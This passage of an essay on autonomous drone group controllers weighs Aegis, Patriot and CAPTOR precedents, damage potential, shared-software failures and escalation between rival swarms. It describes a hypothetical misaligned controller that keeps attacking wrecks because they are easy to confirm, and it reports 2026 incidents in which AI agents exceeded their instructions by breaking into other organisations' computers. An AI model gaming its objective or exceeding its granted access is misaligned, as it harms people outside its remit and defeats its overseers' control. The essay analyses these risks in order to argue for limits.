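Air defence is a harder case for the argument. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the precedents back to SAGE, the network that directed US air defence from the late 1950s. SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. Later it could send updates straight to the weapons. Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, writes that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s, for raids too large for people to handle. In those modes the system selects and engages targets, and the crew can override it.

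The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a "command-and-control (C2) and weapons control system" that can track more than 100 targets. Under a heavy raid, its software may have to divide a limited stock of missiles among many threats and deal with some before others, but nobody thinks that Aegis commands the ship.

The precedent is slightly narrower than it sounds. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) explains that operators normally select the weapon, while the software calculates timing and intercept points. Assigning weapons across several ships also differs from assigning one ship's missiles. *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework* (Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues, 2002) sets out ways for a whole force to agree on a ranking of incoming missiles and then exchange bids over which unit shoots at what, so that no missile is missed or engaged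 by two ships by accident. People would write the rules during planning. This was research with simulations, so it doesn't establish that a fleet has fought this way.

Even so, Aegis in automatic mode seems to do a small part of a commander's job. Navies could accept this because so much else is fixed. In a raid, the system's overriding goal is to stop the missiles, so it seldom has to weigh that goal against another. The targets come to the ship, the raid is usually short, and the crew members who can switch the system off are aboard the ship it defends. The captain's controller, by contrast, searches for its targets over 45 minutes and has to weigh launchers against the road. If the same eight drones only defended a base against incoming missiles, Aegis would be a good precedent for them.

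During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, according to Scharre, the software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. Nine days later, another operator responded to a false missile track by bringing a battery to "ready". The battery was in an automatic mode, so it fired, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

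People failed to prevent either shot, but they stopped the batteries from continuing to fire. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work blames overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Neither record supports leaving air defence entirely to people or to software.

### Should the line be lower or higher?

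One could grant that controllers do some of a commander's work and still think that the important line lies elsewhere.

US policy draws the line lower, at selecting and engaging targets. The United States has defended this line at the UN, arguing that it depends on the function a machine performs, whereas a definition based on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is would soon be out of date. CSIS keeps the same function in its proposed definition and extends it to software. The line is appealing because it is close to the act that kills people.

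Whether a machine selects its own targets is a good test for deciding when an attack needs special review, but a poor guide to who runs the force. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and was designed to release a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. CAPTOR could select its own target, but it did not command anything. The reverse can happen in the valley, where the captain can approve every target while the controller runs the rest of the force.

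The other possibility is that command belongs to the people who set the goals. On this view, the captain commands because the captain decided to protect the convoy, and a program that works out how to protect it is doing staff work, however good its plan is. Taken literally, this would mean that lieutenants don't command either, because the captain sets their goals.

A better argument against calling task assignment command is that a commander must be able to revise a goal. A lieutenant, for example, can conclude that an attack no longer serves its purpose. Most group controllers cannot do this, which is the same gap that the Petrov case exposed. A language-model planner comes closest, because it has to work out what a vague order means.

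### A relation of responsibility

The remaining objection is that command is a relation between people. Commanders receive authority from someone and answer to someone, and a program can do neither. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from the Geneva talks, takes this position, stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requiring a responsible chain of human command. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the commander or operator also stays accountable for the outcome under the American view.

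This is correct, and it is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which gives the controller no authority or responsibility. But people can still be left out of the decisions even if the word "command" is reserved for them. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who must answer for target recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", with ninety seconds to decide. Those commanders at least receive a recommendation, whereas a person may never get the chance to approve a group controller's choice to leave the road.

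The nearest human parallel to a group controller may be a staff officer rather than a lieutenant. Staff officers don't command the units they move around, but they make many decisions in the commander's name. A commander can ask a staff officer why a company is in the wrong place and dismiss the officer if the explanation is poor, whereas with a group controller the commander can only read the log and ask the manufacturer.

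Only people can hold command, but software can do some of the work involved. The practical question is how much harm the software could do if it did that work badly.

### One missile, one group and a whole force

Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a malfunctioning system could do before a person could correct it. He compares weapons that hunt radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while an Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their seekers, the Harpy would be more likely to find something it shouldn't hit, but each can hit only one thing. A drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep firing at the wrong targets until it had no missiles left.

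The same comparison works between levels of control. A program may be faulty, hacked by an enemy, or *misaligned*, which means that it competently pursues a goal its users did not intend. For example, a controller trained to maximise the number of launchers its cameras confirm as burning might learn to keep attacking wrecks, which are easy to confirm. Nobody has documented a misaligned group controller, so that row of the table is based on reasoning from the design.

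| | One missile | The captain's group controller | A force-wide system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | One | Five armed drones | Possibly thousands |
| Duration | Minutes | About 45 minutes | As long as people keep supplying it |
| If faulty | One wrong target | Up to five wrong attacks, and perhaps an unwatched road | The same mistake in many places |
| If hacked | The enemy diverts one missile | The enemy gains a small force already in position | The enemy may also read or change the plans |
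| If misaligned | Little room to pursue the wrong goal | Can turn scouts, relays and weapons towards it | Can redirect other units too |
| More resources | None | Only if it may add drones | Assigning resources is its job |

In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Work writes that tests succeeded, but that officials never fielded it, largely because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high and would grow with the area and length of the search. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy a new weakness to attack. A group controller raises the same problem with more weapons.

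Shared faults matter most at the level of a whole force. Suppose 200 groups fly on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about two groups will fail on an average day, and the chance that ten or more do is roughly one in 25,000. If the failures instead come from a flaw in shared software that affects every group at once, there is a 1% chance that all 200 fail together. The average is still two a day, but an army that could plan for two daily failures might not recover from 200 at once.

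Buying from many suppliers gives armed forces a little of the protection they get from having many different people. CSIS complains that every US drone manufacturer ships its own orchestration software, and wants one layer that could serve all the services and handle millions of data feeds. That would solve a problem, since an Army scout could then call in a closer Navy munition. But a single flaw or intruder could also affect many more systems. A second program would limit the damage, as it would for CCAs.

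CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* takes a more relaxed view of autonomous weapons in general. It judges that commonly voiced fears reflect little real risk to civilians and friendly troops, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process for applying force. This is a sound answer to fears of a single machine out of control, but it is less reassuring about group controllers, because they take over some of that larger process.

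### Two groups facing each other

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force. Scharre points out that an armed drone that can return is different, because a country can send it on patrol before any fighting starts. If the country lets the drone attack without human approval, it may also be delegating the decision to start hostilities.

Two such groups on either side of a border would also react to each other. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Researchers disagree about what started the crash, but automated trading programs at least made it worse. US exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, as they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but nobody has the power to halt both sides in a war.

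In a simple model, a small change in how strongly each side's software retaliates may decide whether a skirmish dies down or escalates. Suppose ten of country A's drones attack by mistake. Country B's software replies with 0.6 drones for every attacker, and A's replies with 1.5 for every one of B's. Each of A's volleys is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times the size of the last, so they shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1 and the fighting dies down. If A's engineers raise their figure to 2, the multiplier becomes 1.2 and the volleys grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4. With 100 drones, A would have almost none left after its sixth volley. If each reply took 30 seconds, A would launch that volley five minutes after its first.

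That exchange would end when the drones ran out, but by then officers on both sides might think that a war had begun. Neither side could have predicted the outcome from its own settings, because it depends on the product of two numbers and each side keeps its own number secret. Each country could program its group to stop after two volleys and wait for a person, though an enemy who learned of the rule would know when to attack.

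Some wargame evidence supports the general worry. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND Corporation study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which is worrying because the level of autonomy is a safety setting. A wargame can make a route to war look plausible, but it can't measure how likely that route is. There is still no evidence on how two real swarms would behave.

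### Where more weapons would come from

Fuel, ammunition and crews tightly limit what a single group can do. The captain's controller can make at most five attacks, because the drones carry five warheads, and their batteries will run down whatever the software does. After that, somebody has to load and launch more drones, and a launch crew that has just heard about a burning farmhouse will probably ask questions first.

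Automatic launchers raise that limit. China's Atlas lorry can launch 48 drones in under two and a half minutes, which leaves its crew little time to learn how the first few are behaving. Orchestration software that accepts many makes of drone could also raise it by adding any compatible vehicle that came into range, if its designers allowed this. This would help a group recover from losses, but it would also let a controller with the wrong goal keep adding drones. Requiring a person to assign each new vehicle would prevent that with little drawback, except when the radio link is down.

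Language models make such limits more important. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Those agents worked with software and networks, not drones, but a language-model orchestrator may work in much the same way. It takes a goal in words, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools, which in its case are vehicles.

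How well the comparison holds depends on what the model can access. A model has few ways to exceed its orders if it only translates speech into a fixed list of commands for drones that a person has assigned, and a separate program rejects anything else. If it could also request aircraft from other units, edit target files and send instructions to other programs, it would be in much the same position as the agents in those incidents, except that it would control weapons.
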